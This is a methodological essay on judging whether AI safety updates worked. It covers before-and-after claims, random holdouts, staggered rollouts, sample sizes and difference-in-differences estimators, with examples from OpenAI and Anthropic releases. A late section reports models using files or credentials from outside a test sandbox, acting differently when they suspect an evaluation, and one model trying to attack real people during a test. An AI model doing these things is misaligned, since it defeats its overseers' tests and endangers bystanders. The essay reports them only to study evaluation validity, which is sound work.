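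OpenAI avoided the crudest form of this error by running the August model on the new tests, which did not exist when that model came out. This removes the jump from the first row to the second, but the jump from the second to the third remains to the extent that the conversations came from the August model's own failures. That remaining jump is probably smaller in practice, since a new version tends to share many of its predecessor's weaknesses.

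The addendum offers a partial check, because it also gives results for eleven older test sets. Scores rose by 65 and 47 points on the new mental health and emotional reliance sets. On the older sets they rose by about 5 points on average, and the extremism score fell slightly. Some of this gap is expected, since the update targeted distress rather than, for example, hate speech. But it also targeted self-harm, and scores on the two older self-harm sets rose from 87 to 93% and from 81 to 89%. Failures fell by a little under half on those two sets, compared with about 90% on the new mental health set. The older sets are imperfect too, because OpenAI built them from difficult cases as well. Even so, it is safer to say that failures fell by almost half after the October update than to rely on the most dramatic figures.

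Evaluators can avoid the problem by sampling conversations without regard to how any model performed on them. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI also estimated rates of disallowed content on a sample resembling real traffic.

Another option is to write the conversations from scratch. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 scenarios designed by a clinical psychologist five times each on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, with identical user messages and settings. An automated grader scored the replies from 1 to 10. Average scores for detecting a crisis rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while scores for avoiding harmful or overreaching advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. In a scenario about panic attacks, the advice score fell by two points. Empathy scores did not change significantly, although many users felt the newer models had lost empathy.

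These are not the versions in OpenAI's comparison, and the models differ in size and type as well as date. The fall in advice scores is still a reason to ask which outcomes a company measured, because an update can improve the outcome in the headline while worsening another.

### Has OpenAI reported concurrent comparisons since?

In a concurrent comparison, some users have the new version and others have the old one during the same weeks. Companies call this an A/B test when they assign users at random. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) used measurements from A/B tests in November, a few weeks after the October report.

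The results were much less striking. Compared with the October version, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly better on mental health, possibly worse on emotional reliance and about the same on self-harm. OpenAI had low confidence in all three findings. It had high confidence only that the other new model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, had improved on emotional reliance. On the fixed tests, however, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version on mental health.

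OpenAI attributes the uncertainty to rare events and small tests. In its October report, it estimated that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking. If a model mishandles a tenth of those, a group that sends a million messages will receive about 50 bad replies. The difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 10 even if their models are equally safe, so an evaluator could easily miss a 20% rise, which is only 10 extra bad replies. The real uncertainty is larger because one user in crisis may send many of the messages.

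The next two cards give even less detail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on fixed tests of self-harm, but that "online experimentation" showed no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI promised to investigate the disparity. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, again says that online experimentation showed no increase, this time for self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. Neither card gives the number of users, the rates or the margins of error, so a reader can't tell whether there was no increase or there were too few cases to detect one.

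Later that month OpenAI announced a safety update that gives ChatGPT short notes on worrying signs from a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others, in long single conversations. Across several conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52% respectively. All four figures are from internal tests designed to be difficult. OpenAI does not give the underlying scores, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The announcement does not report whether safe responses also changed in live conversations.

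OpenAI has used concurrent comparisons mainly to look for signs that a new model is worse. For its largest claims of improvement, it has published before-and-after figures and tests on difficult cases.

### A rise that followed a release

The same difficulties apply when harm goes up. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of them work. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, or that the user hands moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. To study the trend over time, they sampled more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

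Moderate or severe cases became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May, but the timing alone does not show that the new models were worse.

The researchers applied the same classification system to every month, which ruled out a change in measurement. They then checked the mix of topics. In a separate sample from December 2025, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% for software development, so a shift in topics can change the overall rate substantially. Suppose the rate stayed at 8% for relationship conversations and 1% for everything else. If relationship conversations grew from 10% to 20% of the total, the overall rate would rise from 1.7% to 2.4%, an increase of about 40%. In the actual data, the riskier topics did become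 more common, but the rate also rose within them, so the mix of topics can't fully explain the increase.

Sharma and colleagues still do not attribute the increase to the new models. It took place over several months, whereas a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump at release. Signs of vulnerability among users also rose, perhaps because people had become more willing to confide in Claude. The people who give ratings may have changed too. As models get better at basic tasks, fewer users complain about simple mistakes, so emotional conversations make up more of the rated sample even if they are no more common in ordinary use.

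I would put less weight on the first of these reasons than on the other two.

If users moved to the new models over several months, a sudden change in the replies would look gradual in the monthly totals. Comparing old and new models within the same month would help show whether the new models account for the change, if similar people used both.

If the rate had fallen after May 2025, Anthropic could have presented the same chart as evidence that a safety update had worked, but the objections about topics, users and raters would have applied just as strongly.

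### A shock that hides a benefit

Conditions that change over time can also make a useful measure look harmful. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in late September 2026 software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but cyberattacks had not yet risen comparably. Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that two months later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

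Japan has figures for the same weeks. Its privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports of data breaches a month from April to June, and then 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It received 303 in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). Daily reports therefore rose about fivefold, from about 10 in September to about 52 in early October. The numbers are preliminary, and they don't show how many separate attacks occurred, because a single attack on a cloud provider can lead to reports from many companies. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator does not count those separately.

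Suppose an AI company introduced a safeguard on 1 October that stops 40% of attempts to use its model for hacking. Before that date, 100 attempts a month succeeded. If attempts then rose fivefold, 500 a month would succeed without the safeguard and 300 with it. A before-and-after study would show that harm had tripled, even though the safeguard was preventing 200 successful attacks a month. To see the benefit, an evaluator needs a group that faced the same surge without the safeguard.

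A national count of breaches is a poor measure of whether one company's safeguard worked. Many of the attackers in Johnson's article used cheap open models or illegally resold access, and one company's safeguard would do little about attacks that rely on other companies' models.

### Questions to ask about a before-and-after claim

- What would the same calculation show for a group that never received the measure? If nobody has such a group, how fast was harm already changing before the update?
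- Which earlier version is the comparison with, and how many other changes came between the two?
- What else did the company introduce over the same period, and on what dates?
- Did the same definitions, detection system and grader apply before and after?
- Did the mix of users or topics change, and does the improvement hold within each group?
- Who picked the test conversations, and did they pick them because an earlier model had failed? If so, how do both versions do on a random sample?
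- What are the actual rates, the number of cases and the margin of error behind the percentage?
- Which other outcomes did the company measure, and did any get worse?
- If harm had risen by the same amount, would the company have accepted this evidence that its update was to blame?

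## Choosing a rollout design that separates the measure from the calendar

The before-and-after claims lacked a comparison group. A company decides whether to have one when it plans the rollout, so an evaluator needs to get involved by then. The table lists five designs from strongest to weakest, where a stronger design needs fewer assumptions to separate the measure's effect from calendar effects.

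| Design | What it holds still | What the evaluator must assume | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random holdout of users | Period, plus the model's cohort and age | The measure doesn't affect users who lack it | Some users go without the measure |
| Random order of adoption | Period, until the last group adopts | The same, plus no anticipation | Late groups wait for months |
| Switching on and off at random times | Users and model version; period only on average | The effect ends soon after the measure does | The company repeatedly removes a safeguard |
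| Chosen order with a never-treated group | Period, if trends are parallel | Parallel trends, no anticipation and no spillover | Little beyond good records |
| Old and new versions on the same prompts on the same day | Period, users and attackers | Behaviour in the test matches behaviour in use | Keeping old versions running |

### A random holdout

Suppose a company randomly leaves 5% of accounts without a new filter, as a holdout, and gives it to the rest. Both groups use the same model versions on the same dates, so they share the period, the cohort and the version's age. Randomization also makes them alike on average in everything else, such as the share of teenagers or attackers. The harm rate in the holdout therefore estimates the rate the other accounts would have had without the filter, and the evaluator doesn't need to assume parallel trends.

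Model updates during the trial are less of a problem in this design than in most. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run trials of how AI access changes people's performance, and they point out that an update can leave the comparison valid if everyone in the trial receives it at once. The result then describes a changing product instead of one fixed version.

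A holdout with a single start date can't show whether a filter's effect changed because of event time or period. Suppose the filter removes 4 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations in its first month but only 1 in its sixth. Users may have learned to write around it (event time), or a new attack may have appeared that it would have missed even on its first day (period). The company can test this by giving the filter to a random part of the holdout in month 5. If the filter works better in month 6 for these users than for those who have had it since month 1, the earlier group's experience with it is probably the reason. This comparison won't detect what attackers have learned and shared with one another, because both groups face the same attackers.

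Evaluators should also check how the company counts harm. If the count comes from the filter's own logs, only the group with the filter has a count. The same classifier has to grade the replies that users saw in both groups. A later section addresses the objection to leaving some users without a safeguard.

### How many conversations a test needs

Serious harm is rare, so even a perfect lottery can be uninformative. OpenAI's randomised tests of GPT-5.1 ran into this problem. For two equal groups, the number of conversations needed in each is approximately

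n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the harm rate without the measure and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning that a useless measure would produce a "significant" result in 5% of trials. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

Detecting a fall from 10 to 8 harmful replies per 10,000 (p₁ = 0.0010, p₂ = 0.0008) requires an n of about 350,000 per group. The evaluator would expect about 350 harmful replies in one group and 280 in the other. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

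| Situation | Conversations per group |
|---|---|
| Fall from 10 to 8 per 10,000 | 350,000 |
| Fall from 10 to 9 | 1,500,000 |
| Fall from 10 to 8, at the 0.5% level | 600,000 |
| Fall from 10 to 8, but the grader misses half of all harmful replies | 710,000 |
| Fall from 10 to 8, but the grader also flags 10 harmless replies per 10,000 | 740,000 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets the 0.5% level in the third row as the standard for new causal claims. The last two rows suggest that improving the grader can help as much as doubling the size of the trial.

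The groups don't have to be the same size. With a 5% holdout, the company needs about 204,000 conversations without the filter and 3.9 million with it. The trial is larger overall than with an equal split, but fewer conversations go unprotected.

These figures hold only if conversations are independent, but one user's conversations tend to resemble each other. If each user has m conversations, and ρ is the correlation between harm in any two of them, the evaluator should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each group needs almost 700,000 conversations.

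### A random order of adoption

A company that wants everyone to have the measure eventually, but can't or won't introduce it everywhere at once, can randomize the order. In medicine this is called a stepped-wedge trial, because a chart of who has the treatment looks like a staircase. In the 1980s, the Gambia Hepatitis Intervention Study introduced a hepatitis B vaccine to one area after another in random order. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues sees phased product rollouts as a missed opportunity for such trials, since companies often have to release in phases anyway.

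Susan Athey and Guido Imbens show in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* that a lottery removes the need to assume anything about trends. If adoption dates are random, the difference in average outcomes between two adoption cohorts on any date is an unbiased estimate of the effect of adopting on one cohort's date instead of the other's.

"Unbiased" means correct on average over all the rollout orders the company might have drawn. In the invented example from the start, the filter does nothing. Suppose the company randomly picks one of the four regions to get the filter in month 3 and compares it with the other three that month.

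| Region drawn | Its harm rate in month 3 | Average of the other three | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 38 | −8 |
| B | 34 | 36.7 | −2.7 |
| C | 38 | 35.3 | +2.7 |
| D | 42 | 34 | +8 |

The four errors average zero, but the company gets only one draw, and half of the possible draws give an estimate that is off by 8. Subtracting each region's month 2 rate removes the error in every row, so difference-in-differences is still useful after a small lottery.

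Athey and Imbens also show that, with random adoption dates and no anticipation, the usual two-way fixed effects regression estimates a weighted average of the effects of the various adoption dates. The weights sum to one, but some can be negative, a problem discussed in the next section. To interpret the result as the effect of having the measure, the evaluator must also assume that the effect does not depend on how long a region has had it. Athey and Imbens call that assumption very strong, and it is probably false for a filter that engineers keep tuning.

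They also prove that random dates have no testable consequences on their own. Outcome data alone can't show whether a company drew lots or chose an order and called it random, so the company should publish the method before the draw and the full order after the rollout. Publishing the dates in advance would encourage people to change their behavior before the measure starts, which randomizing the dates can't prevent. If a region's launch is delayed, the evaluator should still use the date the region drew, because the delay may be related to harm there.

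The design loses its comparison group when the last region adopts. In the invented example without region D, the evaluator can follow the effect for four months in A and two in B, but can't measure it in C. A long gap before the last adoption, or a small group that never adopts, would keep a comparison group available for longer.

Having few regions is a bigger problem. Suppose local events shift each region's harm rate over the study with a standard deviation of 1 per 10,000. With two regions that have the filter and two that don't, the difference between them has a standard error of 1 per 10,000, however many conversations each region has. A true fall of 2 per 10,000 would then have only about a 50% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level, even on generous assumptions. A company that can switch the filter on account by account should randomise accounts, which gives it thousands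 of units instead of four. When only regions are possible, the company can also calculate p-values from the list of rollout orders it could have drawn, as a later section explains.

### Switching the measure on and off

Some measures apply to everyone at once, for example when they run on shared equipment. A company can still randomise which days the measure is on by grouping the calendar into pairs of days and randomly choosing one day from each pair. Technology companies call this a switchback test. It isn't a staggered rollout, since nobody keeps the measure, but it can come before one.

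The same people use the same model on days with and without the filter. Period effects differ only slightly between neighbouring days, and the differences cancel out on average because the day with the filter comes first in roughly half the pairs. When harm falls by 2 per 10,000 a month, neighbouring days differ by about 0.07 per 10,000. A before-and-after comparison of the same regions over eight months was wrong by 8 per 10,000.

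The evaluator has to assume that the filter's effect ends soon after it is turned off. This is plausible for a filter that checks each reply separately, but less so for crisis routing. Someone who reached a helpline on Monday, when routing was on, may be safer on Tuesday, when it is off, which makes Tuesday look better than it should. An attacker who gives up on Monday and returns on Tuesday makes Tuesday look worse than it should. Leaving out the first few hours after each switch helps if the after-effects are brief. Longer after-effects require longer blocks, which means fewer of them. Even with one-day blocks, a 60-day trial has only 30 pairs to compare, however many conversations it covers.

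The design also can't show whether a filter gets better or worse with months of use, because the filter is never left on for that long. Switching a safeguard off is hard to defend once users rely on it, so a company would do better to run the trial before launch, when users would otherwise have no filter at all.

### Spillover between users and regions

Spillover, when a measure also affects people who don't have it, can spoil any design that uses live traffic. Paskov and colleagues distinguish it from contamination, where people in the comparison group get the treatment. In their field, a participant assigned to work without a chatbot may use one at home. With safety measures, the more likely problem is spillover from attackers moving to unprotected accounts.

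Suppose the harm rate is 10 per 10,000, the filter stops 2 of those 10, and half of the attackers it stops then succeed from an account without the filter.

| Share of accounts held out | Rate with the filter | Rate in the holdout | Apparent reduction | True reduction across all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 8 | 29 | 21 | 0.95 |

The small holdout does much worse because the displaced attackers concentrate on a twentieth of the accounts. They would have to find those accounts first, but a group that controls hundreds of accounts could find them by trial and error. If blocked attackers give up entirely, harm falls in the holdout too, and the comparison understates the benefit rather than overstating it.

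Kelly and colleagues advise matching the unit of randomisation to the way effects spread. If attackers work from many accounts, the company can randomise clusters of accounts that share a device or payment card. If classmates share prompts, it can randomise schools. Larger units contain more of the spillover, but there are fewer of them, so the test has less statistical power.

A company can also measure spillover directly by giving the filter to 20% of accounts in some randomly chosen regions and 80% in others, then comparing the accounts without the filter in the two sets of regions. Any difference beyond chance must be spillover.

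Rolling out a measure by region also doesn't fully separate people who have it from those who don't. People travel, and a virtual private network makes a user in one country appear to be in another. The company may also introduce the measure worldwide after one government asks for it.

### When law or risk sets the order

In most regional rollouts, someone chooses the order. The evaluator can still compare adopting regions with regions that never adopt, but has to argue that outcomes in both groups would have followed parallel trends without the measure. The first thing to check is why that order was chosen.

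For example, on 31 August 2026 the European Union added ChatGPT to the list of very large online services that face the strictest duties under its Digital Services Act, and gave it four months to comply, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The list covers services with more than 45 million monthly users, so ChatGPT was the first chatbot included because of its size.

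An evaluator could compare European users of ChatGPT with its users elsewhere. Both groups use mostly the same model versions, so cohort and age match, but they don't experience the same news or school holidays. The evaluator could also compare European ChatGPT users with European users of smaller chatbots, who share the same calendar but use different models. Similar results from both comparisons would be more convincing than either result alone.

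The start date is less clear. *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU's strictest platform rules* (Stan, 2026) reported the plan on 30 July, a month before the decision. OpenAI could have begun preparing then, or could wait until the end-of-December deadline, so a cautious evaluator would end the "before" period in June. ChatGPT for Teens also arrived in between, for every user under 18 whom OpenAI can detect (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). A comparison with users elsewhere should remove much of its effect, if the evaluator leaves out Australia, where it became fully available later.

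The law also requires OpenAI to assess and reduce risks, which could mean introducing several safeguards on different dates. Because a legal deadline fixes only the last date, OpenAI could use the four months to switch on any one safeguard for European accounts in random order and still finish on time.

Anthropic's staged release of its most capable models is an example of a rollout ordered by risk. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. A small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). By November other organisations could apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and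 Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic lifted the safeguards for the users it trusted most. If those users rarely misuse the model, a simple comparison would show more misuse among people with the safeguards than among people without them. Comparing organisations approved in October with those approved in December would be fairer, since both passed the same checks. If more organisations qualify than Anthropic can admit at once, it could admit them in random order.

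Fable 5.1 came out in September with a more capable model and retuned cybersecurity safeguards, while the biological safeguards stayed the same, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Any change in harmful hacking between Fable 5 and 5.1 therefore mixes the effects of a new cohort and a new measure. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 then blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If the safeguards are equally robust, as Anthropic says, the change mostly removed false alarms. But blocks would also fall if the safeguards missed more attacks or if fewer people attempted one.

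### Old and new versions on the same day

Running the same prompts through both sets of safeguards on the same day would help settle the question. A company that has kept a 2024 model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can run that model today just as it ran in 2024. Demographers can't make a similar comparison, because they can't interview people born in 1980 as they were at 20 alongside today's 20-year-olds.

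A model's saved weights don't change with time, use or outside events. If the prompts, settings and grading also stay fixed, the results can't depend on age or period. As the section on identification showed, comparing versions on one day measures the cohort slope minus the age slope, so when the age slope is zero, the comparison measures the cohort slope alone. Setting the age slope to zero has a physical justification here, unlike the automatic fixes in that section. The evaluator can also test this assumption by running the old version again a month later. If its score changes by more than chance would explain, something wasn't held fixed.

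Keeping everything fixed takes care. Many chatbots receive the current date in hidden instructions, and some search the web, where results change. Even an identical reply can become harmful if it gives the number of a helpline that has since closed.

Fable and Mythos suit this kind of test because they share one model and differ in their safeguards, so any difference beyond chance on the same prompts comes from the safeguards. The evaluator should grade the reply the user receives, because when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Anthropic sends a reply from an older model (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology).

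Same-day tests also need far less data, because evaluators can choose prompts that often cause failures. Detecting a one-fifth fall in the failure rate takes 350,000 conversations per group when the starting rate is 10 per 10,000, but only about 1,450 replies per version when it is 20%. But these tests show how models reply to chosen prompts, not how much harm occurs in use.

#### Why live users and attackers still age

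Analysts can't set the age slope to zero for a model in public use. Cautious users may arrive months after enthusiasts, and people who have used a version for months make different requests than new users do. Attackers also keep finding new ways around the model's safeguards.

Testing a new version with prompts developed against the old one can unfairly favour the new version. Suppose attackers have spent six months on the old version, and their best prompts defeat it 30% of the time. On the new version's release day, the same prompts defeat it 10% of the time. A test that day would show a reduction of two thirds, but if new prompts raised the rate to 30% within six months, the new version would be no safer than the old one was at the same age. A fairer test gives equally skilled attackers the same number of days with each version and lets them write their own prompts.

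### What can change when the model does not

A model's settings can change while its name stays the same. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium on 4 March 2026 and reversed the decision on 7 April. A change on 26 March to how the tool stored data introduced a bug, which Anthropic fixed on 10 April. From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to write less made the code worse.

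InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that neither the model weights nor the API changed. A same-day test through the API would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse results. Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Each change reached a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* mentions another theory from the time, that users had grown used to the tool and noticed its flaws more. That would have been an age effect in the users, and the complaints alone could not have ruled it out.

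Kelly and colleagues recommend pinning model versions for the length of a trial. For a safety measure, the evaluator should also record the hidden instructions, reasoning effort, tools and filters, and run at least part of the test through the product that people use.

Grading standards also change over time, especially when the grader is an AI model that its maker updates. The remedy is to save every reply, shuffle the replies from both versions together, and have one grader score them all without knowing which version produced each one.

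#### Models that suspect a test

It is harder to correct for a model that behaves differently because it suspects a test. Pogorelec reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a model. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. If Anthropic ran the models under the same conditions, no calendar trend can explain the fall from 39% to 3%.

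A model's suspicion that it is being tested might affect its violation rate. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model had this thought equally often in the sandbox and never misbehaved when it did. All the violations would then fall in the other 4% of scenarios, where the rate would be about 78%, twice the overall rate for Mythos 5.

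But a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. Anthropic also scored how often suspicion seemed to shape a choice, and found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). If 43% applied in the sandbox, the violation rate in the other 57% of scenarios could be at most about 5%, still far below 39%. This second calculation seems the better guide, and it suggests that much of the improvement is real. It is still rough, because the figures come from different tests and the score depends on interpreting the model's internal signals. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic does not estimate how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

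A model that believes it is being tested may behave better or worse. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. Believing it was in a test may have made its behaviour worse. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

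Evaluators can check this by running both versions on the same day in two sets of scenarios, one with obvious signs of a test and one built from records of real use. If the gap between the versions is about the same in both sets, suspicion of being tested probably doesn't explain much of it. If the gap is smaller in the realistic set, the company should expect less improvement after release than the test showed.

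## Estimating the effect, or bounding it when no comparison group is left

An evaluator who did not control how a company staged its rollout can often still find a fair comparison in the records. In the invented example, region A adopts a useless filter in month 3 and region C in month 7, while harm falls by 2 a month everywhere. Between months 1–2 and months 3–6, average harm falls from 33 to 27 in A and from 41 to 35 in C, which has not yet adopted the filter. Both fall by 6, so difference-in-differences correctly gives an effect of zero.

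Without region D, this stops working in month 7, when C adopts too. An evaluator can still subtract one region's change from another's, but the answer may be badly wrong.

To see why, suppose the filter has a real effect, removing 1 harmful reply per 10,000 in its first month in a region, 2 in its second and so on, because engineers keep tuning it. Between months 6 and 8, region C's rate now falls from 32 to 26, and the filter accounts for 2 of those 6. Region A's rate, where the filter is older, falls from 20 to 14. Both rates fall by 6 again, so the estimate for C is zero when the true effect is −2. A's filter also improved by 2 over those months, so subtracting A's change removed C's benefit along with the calendar trend.

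### How the usual regression goes wrong

Few evaluators would make that comparison on purpose, but the most common method, a two-way fixed effects regression, includes it automatically. The regression has one constant for each region, one for each month, and a single term for the filter. With two regions and two months, it gives exactly the difference-in-differences estimate. In a staggered rollout, it averages many such estimates, some of which use regions that already have the filter as the comparison group. Borusyak and colleagues call these "forbidden comparisons".

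Their smallest example has two regions and three months. Region A adopts in month 2 and region B in month 3. Write A2 for the true effect in region A in month 2, and A3 and B3 for the effects in month 3. The regression averages two comparisons:

- From month 1 to month 2, only A adopts, so comparing A with B gives A2, which is correct.
- From month 2 to month 3, B adopts while A already has the filter. Comparing B with A gives B3 − (A3 − A2), because A's change includes any change in its own effect.

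The average of the two is

estimate = A2 + B3/2 − A3/2.

Because of the minus sign, the more harm the filter prevents in A in month 3, the less effective it looks. The table shows the calculation for a filter that improves with time and one that gets worse.

| | Growing effect | Fading effect |
|---|---|---|
| A2, A's first month | −4 | −12 |
| A3, A's second month | −12 | −4 |
| B3, B's first month | −4 | −12 |
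| Fair comparison, months 1 to 2 | −4 | −12 |
| Forbidden comparison, months 2 to 3 | +4 | −20 |
| **Regression estimate** | **0** | **−16** |
| True average of the three effects | −6.7 | −9.3 |

The filter whose effect grows prevents harm in every month, but the regression estimates its effect as zero. The filter whose effect fades never removes more than 12 harmful replies, but the regression estimates that it removes 16. Safety filters may well become less effective as users adapt, so this regression could easily overstate how well a company's filter works.

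Data on American tax rebates show something like the fading case, with most of the extra spending coming in the first month. An earlier analysis grouped several weeks' effects into one term, and its results implied that households spent 16 to 23% of the rebate within a quarter. When Borusyak and colleagues removed the forbidden comparisons, the estimate fell to between 8 and 11%.

Negative weights like the one on A3 usually fall on the later effects of early adopters. In the longer example, with regions A, B and C over eight months, the regression gives region A's effect a weight of −15% in both month 7 and month 8. For the filter that improves by 1 a month, it estimates an effect of −0.5, while the true average over all the months with the filter is −2.8. Adding region D, which never adopts, shrinks the two negative weights to −5% each, but the estimate is still only −1.5.

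Borusyak and colleagues also prove when the negative weights vanish. The never-treated regions must have at least as many observations before the first adoption as the later adopters have from that date until they adopt. Region D has 2 (months 1 and 2), while B and C together have 6. Two more regions like D would be enough, as would four more months of data before month 3. Even then, the weights can be very unequal, so the result may not be the average the evaluator wanted. If the filter's effect is the same in every region and month, the forbidden comparisons are fair and make the estimate more precise.

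The bias can be large enough to reverse a result. Freedman, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Difference in Difference Studies With Staggered Treatment Adoption*, simulated a history in which some American states got sulfa drugs, which treat bacterial infections, in 1930, some in 1940, some in 1945 and some never. In the simulation the drugs save more lives each year after they arrive, but the regression estimated that they raised the death rate by 5.1 per 100,000. One cause was the comparison of the 1940 states with the 1930 states, where deaths were already falling steeply because of the drugs. That comparison gave an increase of 54 per 100,000 and had 18% of the weight in the overall estimate.

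Giving each event time its own term in the regression does not fully solve the problem. Abraham and Sun (2018), in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, show that if adoption cohorts respond differently, the estimate for one event time also includes effects from other event times. Estimates for months before adoption can be nonzero even when nothing happened in those months. In survey data on 2,813 older Americans, going into hospital appeared to lower medical spending and raise earnings when analyzed with the standard regression. Both signs reversed when Abraham and Sun let the effects differ between cohorts.

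### The imputation estimator

The remedy is to keep units that already have the measure out of the comparison group. Borusyak and colleagues do this by predicting, or imputing, what each adopter's outcome would have been without the measure:

1. Choose the average effect to estimate, such as the effect over all months with the filter, or only in the third month after adoption.
2. Set aside every observation from a region that has the filter at the time.
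3. Fit one constant for each region and one for each month to the remaining observations.
4. For each observation set aside in step 2, add the region's constant to the month's constant. The sum is the predicted harm rate without the filter.
5. Subtract the prediction from the actual rate, and average these differences with the weights chosen in step 1.

In the earlier example of the improving filter, the 12 untreated observations from regions A, B and C give constants of 34, 38 and 42 for the regions, and of 0, −2, −4, −6, −8 and −10 for months 1 to 6. The predicted untreated rate for region A in month 6 is therefore 34 − 10 = 24. The actual rate is 20, so the estimated effect is −4, which matches the true effect. The method recovers the true effects in A and B up to month 6.

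It gives no estimates once region C adopts, because no comparison group is left. Borusyak and colleagues prove that when everyone eventually adopts, parallel trends and no anticipation are not enough to identify the average effect at any event time equal to or greater than the gap between the first and last adoption dates, which is four months here. An ordinary regression will often produce estimates for those event times anyway, by assuming that the filter works equally well in every region at the same event time, which the evaluator may never have meant to assume.

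Even in month 8, an evaluator who assumes parallel trends can show that the filter works better in the region that has had it longer, without knowing how well it works in either. Region A then has a rate of 14 and region C a rate of 26, a gap of 12, up from 8 in month 1. If trends are parallel, the filter must be removing 4 more harmful replies in A than in C. This matches the true effects, which are −6 in A and −2 in C.

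Real differences in the effect between regions can't be told apart from chance variation, so Borusyak and colleagues count some of them as chance when they calculate standard errors, which makes the margins of error too wide. Their formulas also rely on having many units, so with three or four regions, the randomization tests in a later section are a better guide.

### How Callaway–Sant'Anna and Sun–Abraham differ

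In Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's method, the evaluator makes a separate comparison for each adoption cohort in each month. As Freedman and colleagues describe it, the evaluator takes a cohort's change since its last month before adoption and subtracts the change over the same dates in units that have not adopted yet or never adopt. Region A fell from 32 in month 2 to 20 in month 6, a change of −12. Region C fell from 40 to 32, a change of −8, so the effect is −4, as before. The evaluator then averages the separate effects with whatever weights suit the question.

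Sun–Abraham, the method from Abraham and Sun's paper, is still a regression, but it estimates a separate effect for each cohort at each event time. The evaluator then averages these effects across cohorts, weighting each cohort by its size. Sun–Abraham's comparison group contains only units that never adopt or, if there are none, the last cohort to adopt. Region B had no filter in months 3 and 4, so Callaway–Sant'Anna can use B's data from those months to estimate the effect in A, while Sun–Abraham uses only C as the comparison.

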